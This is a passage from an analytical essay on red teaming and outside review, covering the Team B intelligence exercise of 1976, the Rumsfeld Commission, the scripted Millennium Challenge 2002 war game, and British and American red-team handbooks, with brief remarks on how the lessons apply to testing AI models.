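| Submarine detection | The Soviets might already have a working new system | The threat did not appear |

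The SS-20 entry is the least damaging to Team B, since a government can keep an option without using it. On the others, Team B was too pessimistic each time. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote *Killing Detente*, a history of the episode, went further and said that all of the team's specific allegations about weapons were wrong. The official estimates were also poor. In every year from 1978 to 1985, even the low end of their forecast for Soviet warheads was above the true number, so an outside panel could have done the most good in those years by pushing the estimates down.

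Soviet leaders' intentions are harder to check. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The papers show that Soviet missiles were less accurate, and their silos weaker, than the Americans believed. The force could not have carried out a successful first strike, and Podvig found strong signs that the Soviets had never tried to build one that could. Former Soviet officials gave a similar account in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. They recalled that by the late 1960s Moscow had accepted that nuclear forces served to deter. They also said the Soviet high command had studied American missile silos, noticed that they were lightly protected and close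 together, and concluded that the Americans meant to strike first, much as Team B concluded about the Soviets.

Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat and argues that American analysts still make some of the errors it identified. The political scientist Richard Betts draws a distinction that explains much of the disagreement, between how an army plans to fight if war comes and whether its government is willing to start one. Soviet military doctrine was plainly offensive, as Team B said, and hardly anyone denied it. There was much less evidence that Soviet leaders would risk a nuclear war to get what they wanted, but Team B often wrote as if the doctrine proved they would.

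### The submarine detector nobody had seen

American missile submarines were the part of the nuclear force most likely to survive a surprise attack, so it mattered whether the Soviets could find them. Navies mostly track submarines by sound, and the Soviets were behind in this. They were also spending heavily on other methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake or its effect on the earth's magnetic field. According to the 1975 estimate, they had little chance of success in the open ocean within ten years.

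Given all this spending, Team B found the absence of a deployed detection system "difficult to understand". The panel suggested that the failure to see one could mean the Soviets had already deployed some such systems and would deploy more.

A small calculation shows what is wrong with this. The numbers are only an illustration and come from neither side of the dispute. Suppose an analyst begins with a 20% probability that the Soviets have a secret detection system. If they do, it is 90% likely that American intelligence will see no sign of it. If they don't, it is certain to see none. The analyst then learns that there has been no sign. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

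(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 1.00) = 0.18 / 0.98 ≈ 18%.

The probability falls only a little, because a well-hidden system would probably have stayed hidden. If the analyst had expected an even chance of seeing evidence of a real system, the probability would have fallen to 11%. On these assumptions, finding no evidence can never by itself raise the probability, because that result is certain if there is no system and can't be more likely if there is one.

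Other evidence could raise the analyst's estimate, and Team B could point to heavy Soviet spending on research. Suppose such spending is twice as likely if the Soviets have a working system as if they don't. It would raise the estimate from 20% to 33%, and the lack of any sighting would then lower it to 31%. An analyst could therefore be quite worried about Soviet research and still treat the lack of any sighting as weak evidence against a working system.

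A lack of evidence can be suspicious when it breaks a pattern. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and correctly suspected a secret weapons programme. Physicists normally publish on an exciting subject, so the gap was more likely if the work had become secret. Nobody had regularly seen Soviet submarine detectors before 1976, so failing to find them broke no pattern.

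The panel also made a more modest and sounder argument, that the chance of a Soviet success was not zero and that the estimate was too confident for a ten-year forecast. The Navy tightly controlled much of the relevant evidence, and Team B wanted a full review of it before anyone made such a forecast. It asked that the reviewers be scientists "of indisputable neutrality as concerns the outcome", a standard nobody had applied to Team B itself.

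### The argument over the exercise

The Senate committee looked only at procedure and declined to judge which team was right about the Soviet Union. It thought outside review was legitimate and found the two technical panels the most rewarding part, with give and take between insiders and outsiders. These panels had narrow subjects, such as how close a Soviet missile would land to its target. Engineers who disagree on such subjects can at least compare their calculations. American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy still rose too high soon afterwards, though Garthoff attributes this to new Soviet tests and not to the panel.

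The committee was much harder on the objectives panel. In its view, the choice of members had predetermined the outcome. The panel had also spent much of its effort on old estimates, although it had been agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the current one. The two teams were therefore not really answering the same question, so comparing their answers is less useful. Pipes defends the decision to review old estimates. The CIA had asked the panel to avoid "recriminations", but its members expected to disband within months and thought that a better estimate would do little good if the agency kept using the same faulty methods. Pipes compares this with the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which examined NASA's management as well as the rocket.

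Senators on the committee disagreed. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He noted that the Defense Department already had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department, so the process had hardly shut out pessimists. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to pick members who disagreed with the estimates, since the purpose was to learn why the estimates had been wrong. He argued that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used sceptics of the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it is true.

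Wallop had a point, but the later evidence on accuracy mostly counts against the team he was defending. Moynihan's argument is the strongest defence of how the panel was chosen. An advocate can be useful, as in a courtroom, provided someone argues the other side equally hard. Team A was not doing that, because it had to produce a text for agencies that disagreed with one another. The exercise therefore set a committee against a group of advocates. Garthoff thought the government had needed a "Team C" with more imagination. A panel chosen to argue that the estimates exaggerated the threat would have given Team B a proper opponent, but nobody set one up.

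Pipes also argued that a statement is true or false whatever the motives of the person making it. He was right, so people had to answer Team B's arguments on their merits. But most readers of an intelligence report can't check the evidence themselves and have to rely partly on what experts concluded. If ten people known to hold a view meet for twelve weeks and still hold it, a reader learns very little from their agreement, because it was likely whether or not the view was true.

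### Independence and neutrality

Team B had a good deal of independence from the CIA but was not neutral on the main question. The CIA approved its members and supplied its evidence, but could not control its conclusions or stop it from attacking the agency's record. The group was committed to one answer before it began, and its organisers had not wanted a neutral group.

Team B was not very independent of the CIA's rivals. Air Force intelligence had argued since about 1960 that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority, and it repeated this dissent in most of the relevant estimates for thirty years. Two of Team B's ten members were Air Force generals, one of them still serving. Another member, Graham, had run a different military intelligence agency that took a darker view of the Soviets than the CIA did. Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, briefed the team, and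 his own dissent from the 1976 estimate was the most alarmed. Much of what sounded like a fresh outside opinion had been in the estimates' footnotes for years, so anyone who chooses outside testers, including for AI models, should ask whose view those testers already share.

### The leaks

The rules required secrecy, partly to prevent anyone from using the findings for partisan ends, but the story leaked while the work was still going on. The *Boston Globe* described the exercise on 20 October 1976, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page on 26 December. After a senior CIA official confirmed that the agency was already talking to the *Times* reporter, Pipes gave him a short interview. Nobody has established who leaked the story first.

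The leaks were political because they came just before Jimmy Carter became president. He had promised to cut the defence budget by $5 billion and pursue a new arms control treaty with Moscow, known as SALT II. An official finding that the Soviets wanted superiority would make both harder. Henry Kissinger, the outgoing secretary of state, called the exercise an attempt to "sabotage SALT II". Pipes replied that the advisory board had proposed the exercise long before anyone knew who would win the election, which is true but does not explain the leaks.

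Because the report stayed secret, each side argued over newspaper summaries. Some politicians attacked Team B for claiming that the Soviets were already ahead, although it had studied Soviet aims and deliberately avoided comparing Soviet and American forces. Pipes complained that no congressional committee had invited any Team B members to testify. The Senate committee did interview leading members of both teams, and it changed its report after some Team B members commented on it. It concluded that the leaks, a kind of failure the Defense Science Board later warned about, had reduced the value of the exercise.

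They did not stop the panel's ideas from spreading. In early 1978 Moynihan wrote that the team's view had gone "from heresy to respectability". Pipes joined President Reagan's National Security Council staff in 1981 and believed that the estimates written after 1976 strongly influenced Reagan's defence policy. The estimates may have had some influence, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 would have strengthened the case for more military spending even without Team B.

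### The Rumsfeld Commission of 1998

Twenty years later Congress tried outside review again, on a similar question. A 1995 estimate had concluded that no country other than the established nuclear powers would acquire, within fifteen years, a missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states. Many Republicans suspected that the danger had been played down to avoid building missile defences. A panel under Robert Gates, a former director of central intelligence, reviewed the estimate in 1996 and found that the technical case for it was stronger than the estimate had shown. Congress had also provided for the separate commission that Rumsfeld later led.

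This group was more mixed than Team B. Republican leaders in Congress had the main say in choosing six of the nine members, and Democratic leaders in choosing three. The members included Wolfowitz, who had advised Team B, and Richard Garwin, a physicist and long-standing critic of missile defence. In July 1998 they unanimously concluded that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to hit the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and that Washington might not know about the decision for several of those years. They also warned against expecting poorer countries to test missiles as thoroughly as the United States did, a sensible caution against mirror-imaging. At the end of August North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but the third stage surprised American intelligence and made the commission look prescient.

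The 1995 estimate looks better over a longer period, since North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, well after the fifteen years were up. The commission's forecast is hard to score because its five years began with a secret decision that outsiders might not be able to date. The submarine example shows that the absence of evidence usually is some evidence of absence, contrary to Rumsfeld's favorite saying, though it may be very weak when the other side is good at hiding things.

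The commission's agreement still deserved more weight than Team B's. Wolfowitz's view that the threat was serious was predictable, but Garwin had no political reason to sign the report. When supporters of missile defence cited it as an argument for building a national system, Garwin objected that the commission had assessed only the threat and had not endorsed any defence against it.

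## What did Millennium Challenge 2002 show about sponsors who control the test?

The organisers of Team B chose people who were likely to reach the conclusion they wanted. The US military instead chose a well-known critic of its ideas to command the enemy force in Millennium Challenge 2002, its largest war game. The critic, retired Marine lieutenant general Paul Van Riper, sank much of the American fleet in a few minutes. The controllers then refloated the ships, took over Van Riper's forces and steered the game to an American victory. The exercise is now the usual example of a rigged war game. The documents support most of that reputation, although the sponsor had better reasons for intervening than the popular account suggests.

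### A promise of free play

The sponsor was US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters in Virginia that worked out how the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines could fight together. Its main idea was "rapid decisive operations", which meant finishing in weeks what had taken months. Analysts would use a method called operational net assessment, pooling what the whole government knew about an enemy and studying it as a system. Commanders would then use "effects-based operations" to hit the military, economic or political points where action would most change the behaviour of the enemy's leaders. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002) gives the hypothesis the game was to test, which was that these methods and a better headquarters would let American forces carry out such operations against "a determined 2007 enemy".

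Van Riper doubted both the concept and the way the command tested it. A year earlier, in an experiment called Unified Vision 2001, he had played a landlocked regional power with 21 ballistic missiles deep underground. The controllers told him that the United States had destroyed all of them. The blue team had never known where the missiles were, but the controllers assumed that future sensors would find them. According to Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, the command then told Congress that the experiment had supported its concepts. Van Riper complained and was promised an honest exercise with free play the next time. He also objected that the command had used his name in material declaring the concept validated, which he called "a mistruth at best" in remarks reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Verbatim* (2002).

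Congress had ordered Millennium Challenge 2002, which ran from 24 July to 15 August. It took two years to prepare, cost $250 million and involved about 13,500 people at some 25 sites. The official report, whose opening page is in the Hoover Institution's wargaming archive, calls it the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted. Most of the fighting took place in 42 linked computer models, but real paratroopers and Marines also had to land on American training grounds.

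Lieutenant General B. B. Bell of the Army led a blue team of about 350 people, while Van Riper had about 90. Van Riper played a rogue general who held the south of a Persian Gulf country resembling Iran or Iraq, some disputed islands and a stock of chemical weapons. Gary Luck, a retired Army general, led the white cell. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had personally picked Van Riper. He told reporters on 18 July that the game was "free play" and that the opposing force could win. Before the game, he also said in an official DVIDS news story, *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, that he expected some of the things being tested to fail.

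### The opening strike

The most detailed account of what followed is Van Riper's 21-page memo, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), which he finished on 12 August, three days before the game ended. Nate Jones requested it in 2013 while working at the National Security Archive, and five government offices reviewed it before the Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024 (National Security Archive, 2024). In the memo, Van Riper grades how much each constraint on his force would distort the results. He rated several as minor, which makes his more serious complaints easier to believe.

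Some constraints were in place before play began. Blue did not have enough staff to play around the clock, so the controllers declared the night shift, from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m., "non-experimental" and barred red from starting any significant attack during it. Blue's ships and advance units also began the game inside the Gulf. Red had planned to slow their arrival by laying mines and firing missiles from merchant ships, but the controllers did not allow it.

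The rules on equipment also favoured blue. Red had to document every capability it wanted and show that it could plausibly have it by 2007, but blue had an airborne laser and other systems that the Pentagon did not expect to field until after 2007. Van Riper calculated that blue fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than it could have had even if the first batch, due in 2008, had arrived a year early. He advised drawing no conclusions from blue's success in missile defence.

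On 25 July blue and its regional partners issued eight demands, to be met by the morning of 27 July. Van Riper's character had twice tried to open talks without success. The Bush administration had recently announced a policy of pre-emption, so he decided to strike first. His forces avoided radio, which the Americans could intercept. Couriers carried the most sensitive orders, and control towers signalled takeoffs with flashing lights. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), red's boats had circulated until blue thought their movements were normal, and the signal to attack was a code word in a broadcast call to prayer.

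Red then fired more missiles from the ground, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft than the fleet's defences could handle. Van Riper told Zenko that it was over in five or ten minutes. The missiles did most of the damage. Retellings often give much of the credit to swarms of explosive speedboats, but Van Riper wrote in the memo that the small boats had minimal effects.

Blue had some clues to red's plan. The day before the attack, red had rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and blue did not react. An intelligence summary had already noted that red's flights looked like practice for timing missiles from ships and aircraft to reach a valuable American ship at almost the same moment. Operational net assessment, one of the concepts under test, was meant to turn such clues into a warning, and its failure to do so was a real finding.

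### How many ships sank?

Accounts of the losses differ. Zenko gives 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships, which carry troops for a landing. Jones also gives 19 in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. The *Guardian* reported 16 soon after the game, and many later accounts repeat that number.

The memo shows how much such a total depended on who judged the hits. A retired naval officer assessed them ship by ship and judged that the losses included major warships and amphibious ships. He had 30 years' experience in surface warfare and had commanded a group that trained crews in damage control. The controllers worked backwards from the minimum number of ships that blue needed to carry on, and ruled that only four ships had been destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships.

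Kernan later gave reasons to distrust the expert's total as well. At a Pentagon briefing that September, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he said the real ships had to stay in narrow lanes near the American coast, away from commercial traffic, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match. Ships that would normally have stayed over the horizon suddenly appeared just off the enemy's shore, and Van Riper attacked at about that time. The models of the ships' self-defence systems had also started shooting at civilian traffic, so the controllers had turned those systems off.

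These are serious faults. Van Riper knew of a related one, that blue's missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. When the naval expert removed every hit by such a missile, this restored only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. This suggests that the result did not depend on that fault, but the objection about where the ships were still stands, so the strike is poor evidence of how many ships a real fleet would have lost.

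It is much better evidence about the blue staff. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, could see both sides and knew the attack was coming. He told reporters that blue's staff had "absolutely no idea", though Bell had sensed that an attack was coming from talking to other commanders. A software error that puts a ship in the wrong place does not explain why the staff missed an attack the enemy had rehearsed the day before.

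### How the controllers took over

Luck telephoned Kernan with the news. Real troops were waiting to take part in the landings, which made no sense without a fleet, so Kernan had the white cell refloat the ships. Bell's team applied what it had learned and fought off further attacks. The intervention would have been fairly easy to defend if it had ended there, since organizers can record a defeat and then restart a war game to learn something else.

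The rules for the night shift changed on 28 July and again on 29 July, which by Van Riper's count made three sets of rules in three days. In the last version, both sides could move their forces, but on land only blue could start a fight. Zenko describes a rule under which neither side could attack at night, but the messages reproduced in Van Riper's memo support Van Riper's account. Van Riper thought the changes had done little harm beyond distracting his staff.

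The interference with Van Riper's command on 29 July was far more damaging. The exercise director, Brigadier General Jim Smith, began sending instructions directly to red's chief of staff, George Utter. That morning, Van Riper had just issued orders when he found Utter giving the staff different ones. Utter was a full-time employee of Joint Forces Command, and Smith was his boss outside the exercise, according to an *Army Times* report that Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) quotes. Van Riper told the newspaper that he gave up command so that Utter would not have to choose between him and Smith.

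He stayed on as an adviser, which explains why he quit according to some accounts, while General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he did not resign. Both versions are accurate in a sense, but from 29 July blue no longer faced an enemy commander who made his own decisions.

The controllers' messages from that afternoon show that they directed red in his place. They told red to switch on its surviving air defence radars so that blue could find and bomb them. If that did not clear a path for the transport aircraft in time, the controllers would turn off whatever was left. They also forbade red to fire on the aircraft bringing in the troops. The memo lists other interventions, with the reasons the controllers gave.

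| Date | What the controllers did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 27–28 July | Refused two requests to have terrorists shoot down blue transport or tanker aircraft | For the first, the computer handling blue's deployment could not stop or change its run |
| 29 July | Refused red's plan to use sarin, a nerve agent, if blue invaded the mainland | It did not fit the enemy commander's "persona" |
| 1 August | Refused chemical weapons again | Blue's response would have required a higher level of secrecy than the game had |
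| 5 August | Had red's troops surrender on two of the four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |
| 5–9 August | Scripted the enemy commander's location each day until his planned death | Blue's sensors could not find him |

The last two entries are the hardest to defend. Blue had too few troops for the island task and could not find its target in the other, and the controllers supplied what was missing. Van Riper acknowledged that the troop problem might have had an innocent cause, such as a red force that was too large from the start or models that left it with too many survivors. But he also thought operational net assessment might have failed to show blue where to concentrate its forces. Because the garrisons were ordered to surrender, nobody could tell which explanation was right.

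The controllers also had trouble imagining an enemy who did without modern communications. Those writing the game's intelligence assumed that once blue had destroyed red's main network, red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which blue could intercept. They changed their minds only after detailed briefings on Van Riper's methods. This was mirror-imaging by the people running the test, who could have made the game follow their mistaken assumption.

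### The sponsor's case

Kernan's main defence was the schedule. Congress had required live forces as well as simulation, and the services could spare the large transport aircraft for only 36 hours because of the war in Afghanistan. The war had also made the headquarters that had prepared for the exercise unavailable, so Bell's corps stepped in with less than two weeks' notice. If red had contaminated the landing zones, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere, but Kernan could not do either without losing the landings.

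Pace gave much the same reason in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002). When Van Riper wanted to use chemical weapons in the game, his target was a force of actual troops on the ground, and stopping them would have wasted the time and money spent getting them there. Pace said he "absolutely" believed that the game was not rigged. He justified the refloating by saying that a force killed on the first day could either sit idle for the next 13 days or come back to life and provide 13 more days of experiment.

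The schedule is a good reason for protecting the landings from a chemical attack, but the "persona" is a weaker one. Cash said his staff had worked hard on the rogue general's character and that some of the moves Van Riper wanted to make didn't fit it. But Van Riper had already written in his August memo that the profile he was using, which came from Cash's own directorate, clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons if blue invaded the mainland. Someone playing an enemy should stay in character, but a sponsor that can decide during the game what the character would do can rule out any move it finds awkward.

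Kernan and Pace also distinguished an exercise, in which two sides fight and the better one wins, from an experiment, which holds conditions steady to see what a change does. Kernan thought that Van Riper saw it as an exercise and, because he had stayed out of the planning, did not know about many of the limits on the game. Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, Kernan's deputy, denied that anyone had "cooked" the books and said that Van Riper had been free in some parts of the game and constrained in others so that the experiment could go on.

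The distinction is sound, and it means some of the results still stand. The blue commander planned the landings from an aircraft flying across the country, in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders for all but about 15 minutes. The system that made this possible cost about $500,000, and scripting red's missiles had no bearing on whether it worked. Kernan said that for one raid he cared less about whether blue won than about how quickly it could plan.

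But the command's own hypothesis was about beating a determined enemy, and no one can test that against an enemy told to turn off his air defences. Kernan nearly conceded this at the September briefing, when he said he wished he had not used the words "free play".

Kernan also claimed less for the concepts than is often supposed. According to Zenko, officials stressed soon after the game that it had validated all 11 major concepts. But by 17 September Kernan was saying that effects-based operations were not ready and that the tools for operational net assessment did not yet exist. Myers, whose article is otherwise very favourable, wrote that American forces could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations on the scale desired. So the scripting did not lead the command to approve everything it had set out to test, but it did deprive the command of evidence about why two of its central ideas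 were falling short.

### The official verdict and Zenko's objection

Joint Forces Command eventually admitted most of what Van Riper had alleged. In its 752-page final report, it stated that the opposing force's free play "was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted" and that the scripting had ensured a blue victory. Yet according to Jones, the same report called the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful". The command took years to release the report to the public. Jones dates the release to 2012, while Zenko gives 2010 in one place and says in another that it took ten years.

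The Defense Science Board had reached a similar view by September 2003, when it called the game "more demonstration than experiment". The Board did not object to control itself. It understood that the command had meant to record when and why it constrained the red force, and what further analysis the constraints would require. With that record, readers could at least have set aside the results that came from the script.

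Zenko, who interviewed most of the senior officials involved, thinks the usual story relies too much on Van Riper. Van Riper was already a prominent sceptic of the military's faith in new technology, and he set out to win outright and expose the concepts' weaknesses. He also doubted beforehand that the command would play fair. The command was determined to validate ideas that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was promoting. Zenko considers the game's failings more or less inevitable, given what Congress had demanded and how unclear the lines of authority were.

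This correction is fair, but it bears more on who was to blame than on what happened. The two most damaging claims are that the controllers took over red's decisions and that they fixed the ending. These claims do not rest on Van Riper's word alone, because he reproduced the controllers' messages and the command later admitted the scripting. Some critics have gone further than Zenko and accused Van Riper of cheating. A commenter on the Fabius Maximus post alleged that Van Riper had invented missile boats too small to carry their missiles, but offered no documents when the blog's host asked for them.

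The strike made a strong impression on Bell, whom it had beaten. He thought Van Riper had done exactly what he was supposed to do, and by his own estimate went on to set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands. Van Riper gave six copies of his memo to senior leaders at Joint Forces Command and never heard back. Kernan had read it by September and said his staff was assessing it with the rest of the data. But Kernan was both the sponsor and the only person who could protect Van Riper from above, so Van Riper had nobody else inside the command to appeal to.

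### Restricting, overruling and ignoring

A sponsor who does not want bad news can restrict the test so that it produces none, overrule the result, or accept the result and do nothing about it. Joint Forces Command did some of all three. These responses differ in how much harm they do and how easily outsiders can detect them, and those differences matter just as much when an AI company pays for tests of its own model.

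Restriction is the hardest to judge from outside because there may be no unwelcome result to point to. The controllers did not let red lay mines before the game began, so nobody knows whether doing so would have delayed the American fleet. Restrictions can also be reasonable, and every exercise has some, but the sponsor should take account of them afterwards. With red restricted in this way, blue's safe arrival in the Gulf could not count as evidence that it knew how to get there.

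When a sponsor overrules a result, people can at least compare the original with the official one, as Van Riper did with the ships. In the best-known earlier case, Rear Admiral Ugaki overruled the umpires in the Japanese navy's games before Midway. The U.S. Naval Institute instead blames the umpires, saying they cancelled the sinking of several carriers to avoid offending their superiors. Masatake Okumiya, the umpire in the most familiar version, recalled that his dice had given American bombers based on Midway nine hits and sunk two carriers. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which sank only one carrier, and that carrier returned for the next stage of the games.

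Ugaki's first ruling may not have been absurd. In the real battle, aircraft based on Midway hit no Japanese carriers, while dive bombers from the American carriers sank all four. Someone at the games had also asked about enemy carriers, and the planners let a vague answer stand. That was probably a more costly mistake than overturning the ruling.

The Federal Aviation Administration seems mostly to have ignored the results of its red team's airport tests, which were not in serious dispute. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's leaders, told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that managers had ordered the team not to write up some of its findings and not to return to the airports that had done worst. Without return visits, the agency had no good way of knowing whether those airports had fixed anything. He said the agency had also begun to warn airports before supposedly secret tests, which would have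 made later results look better without making anyone safer.

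## What do the British and American handbooks tell a red team to do?

The Defense Science Board had wanted a guide to best practice in red teaming. Over the following decade, the US Army and the UK Ministry of Defence both produced handbooks and kept revising them. The CIA's *Tradecraft Primer* of 2009 covers some of the same techniques for intelligence analysts. All three organisations were writing mainly for people who challenge a plan or a judgement on paper, so their advice is mostly about getting a group of officers to admit their doubts. Little of it concerns physical tests such as breaking into a naval base.

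### From teams to habits of mind

The American handbooks came from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, a school the Army set up at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to teach red teaming. The sixth version, the *Red Team Handbook* (2012), defined red teaming as a function for avoiding groupthink, mirror-imaging, "cultural missteps, and tunnel vision". Version 7, the *Red Teaming Handbook*, described it as an "independent capability" that lets commanders explore alternatives from the viewpoints of partners and adversaries. That version also circulates as *The Applied Critical Thinking Handbook 7.0*, under the name of TRADOC G-2, the intelligence staff of the Army's training command. By version 9, the *Red Team Handbook* of the late 2010s, the school had dropped the word "independent" and defined red teaming as "a flexible cognitive approach to thinking and planning". The school's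 director called the practice "a form of risk management for the human brain".

The British made the same move more openly. The UK Ministry of Defence's publication page dates its first guide to 2010. The 2013 edition was about using independent teams, and it divided their work into diagnostic, creative and challenge phases. The *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), which replaced it, no longer focuses mainly on formal teams. The ministry had found that they were slow to assemble and needed a lot of staff, so it now recommends a "red team mindset", the habit of applying quick techniques to one's own work. The official definition still calls red teaming "independent", which is hard to reconcile with planners checking their own plan. The ministry itself says that one advantage of a separate team is a fresh view from people who had no part in the planning.

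It did keep some independent challenge at the top. Modern Civil Service's *Wargaming and red teaming* (2023), a government blog post, describes an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge that advised the defence secretary and used war games and red teams to test strategies before anyone carried them out. The handbook is also still in use. WiredGov's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) recommended it to all government departments that April.

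The ministry distinguishes a red team, which challenges its own side's plans, from a red cell, which takes the viewpoint of an adversary or another outside party. The cell should consist of experts on that adversary and work apart from its own side's planners, so that it doesn't know what they intend. The Americans treat both jobs as red teaming. The Leavenworth school said a red team helps planners, reviews finished plans and imitates the enemy, but it left the Army's intelligence school to teach the last of these.

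The CIA's primer describes twelve techniques in three groups. Diagnostic techniques are for testing evidence and assumptions, contrarian ones for arguing against the accepted view, and imaginative ones for looking for possibilities that analysts have missed. In "red team analysis", only one of the twelve, analysts write as if they were the foreign leader or group they are studying. Because analysts mostly apply the techniques to their own work, they don't need much guidance on sponsors or protection. The Army's 2012 handbook sorts many of its techniques under the same three headings.

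The ministry arranges its techniques by the stage a decision has reached: gathering information, making sense of it, choosing a solution and planning. Each stage has quick techniques for a busy team and, for a red team, slower ones that can take hours. The Leavenworth school insisted that red teaming has no formula, although it advised starting early. It suggested that groups meeting in a session collect many ideas before they analyse them, argue about them and narrow them down.

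Both handbooks put a lot of emphasis on getting junior people to speak. In the simplest British technique, everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and the most senior go last. The American handbook also uses anonymity. In an exercise called "5 Will Get You 25", each person writes an idea on a card, such as the biggest threat to the plan. The cards then go round five times, and each time whoever holds a card scores it from 1 to 5 without looking at the earlier scores. An exercise like this could have helped the officers at the Japanese war games before Midway who privately thought the plan underrated the enemy. But an idea needs high scores from several people to get a high total, so an objection that only one specialist understands may score badly.

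### Who protects the team, and who hears from it

In the British system, a sponsor sets the question and the scope, gives the team any authority it needs, and must be prepared to act on the team's findings. The ministry prefers to form a team for a single project rather than keep a permanent one. It thinks the ideal team has six members, with a mix of subject experts and good analysts who know nothing about the subject.

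The American school did not prescribe a form for the team, but the Army created permanent red team posts. The team belongs to the commander, though it may work directly for the chief of staff. The school listed top cover, meaning protection from senior leaders, among a red team's essential needs. It also warned against filling a team with people the organisation "can afford to give up".

Neither handbook offers much help to a red team with a bad sponsor. The Leavenworth school wrote in version 7 that "dictatorial or toxic leaders are incompatible with successful red teaming". The ministry warns that an unscrupulous recipient may use red teams selectively for "hatchet jobs". The 2012 American handbook reprints a related warning from the commission that reviewed intelligence on weapons of mass destruction in 2005. The commission wanted contrarian groups that were "licensed to be troublesome",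 but it did not want them to argue only for a harder line than the official one, as Team B did.

The two countries differ most on reporting. A British red team gives its sponsor a written report, a briefing or both, and the people who made the plan will probably see the findings too. The ministry asks for fair, impersonal criticism that does not avoid hard truths. An American red team mostly stays in the background and gives individual staff officers what the 2012 handbook calls "quiet input". If the staff dismisses something critical to the mission, the team tells the officer concerned that the commander will have to settle it.

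Staff officers probably find quiet advice easier to accept, and a team that embarrasses them may soon be shut out of meetings. But the commander may never hear the advice. NWDC's *Maritime Commander's Red Team Handbook*, a US Navy manual, describes modern commanders as surrounded by "gate keepers, sycophants" and a cautious hierarchy, the people an Army red team would approach first. Quiet advice also leaves no record, so if the plan fails, nobody can tell whether the red team missed the flaw or the staff ignored the warning. A written report can go unread too, but an inspector can at least find it afterward.

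The 2012 handbook also tells red teams to recommend only what the command can carry out. This prevents idle criticism, but a team that followed it too strictly might not report a serious flaw because it had no feasible fix to offer.

### Testing assumptions, evidence and plans

A key assumptions check, which the ministry calls an assumptions review in its longer form, starts with a written version of the plan. The team marks every assumption the planners stated and then looks for those they didn't. Words such as "typically" and "would have to be" often give these away. For each one, the team asks:

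- how confident the planners are, and on what evidence
- whether it was true in the past but may not be now
- what would make it false
- how the plan would have to change if it were.

The red team then rates each assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported. In the CIA's version, analysts keep only the assumptions that must be true for their judgement to stand.

In Millennium Challenge, someone running a check like this could have exposed the assumption that red would fall back on phones, by asking what blue would listen to if red used couriers.

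A premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, works backwards from an imagined failure. The ministry tells the team to assume that the plan has failed spectacularly and to describe what the failure looks like. The team then lists the immediate causes, usually between two and six, and traces each one back, cause by cause, to a decision in the plan. Finally, it proposes a change to that decision.

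Suppose officers planning a landing on a defended island imagine that it has failed and work backward to find out why. They imagine that it failed because several transports sank in the harbour approach. The transports hit mines, which were still there because the planners had sent every minesweeper somewhere else. The planners can change that decision. The exercise makes it easier to voice a doubt because finding causes of failure is everyone's job, but it can't help if nobody in the room thinks of mines.

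Teams use analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer, to work out what is happening or has happened. The team draws up a table with mutually exclusive explanations as the columns. Each row is a piece of evidence, an assumption, or the absence of something the team would expect to see. The team marks whether each row is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. It ranks the explanations by how little evidence contradicts them, because evidence that fits a favourite theory often fits its rivals too. It then identifies which rows best distinguish between the explanations and checks whether the ranking would change if one of those rows were wrong.

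One example is the 1976 argument over whether the Soviets had a working new system for detecting submarines. Heavy Soviet spending on research fits both explanations. So does the lack of any sighting, if the Soviets could have hidden a working system, and the method requires the analyst to write down that assumption. Neither fact helps much in choosing between the explanations, so the analyst has to look for evidence that would, such as Soviet ships repeatedly turning up near American submarines on patrol.

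Ticks and crosses are a crude way to weigh evidence. The lack of a sighting was weak evidence against a secret system, but with a tick in both columns it counts as no evidence at all. The ministry allows double ticks and crosses for strong evidence, which helps a little. Counting crosses can also mislead when the rows are not independent, because three reports from the same informant may count against an explanation three times.

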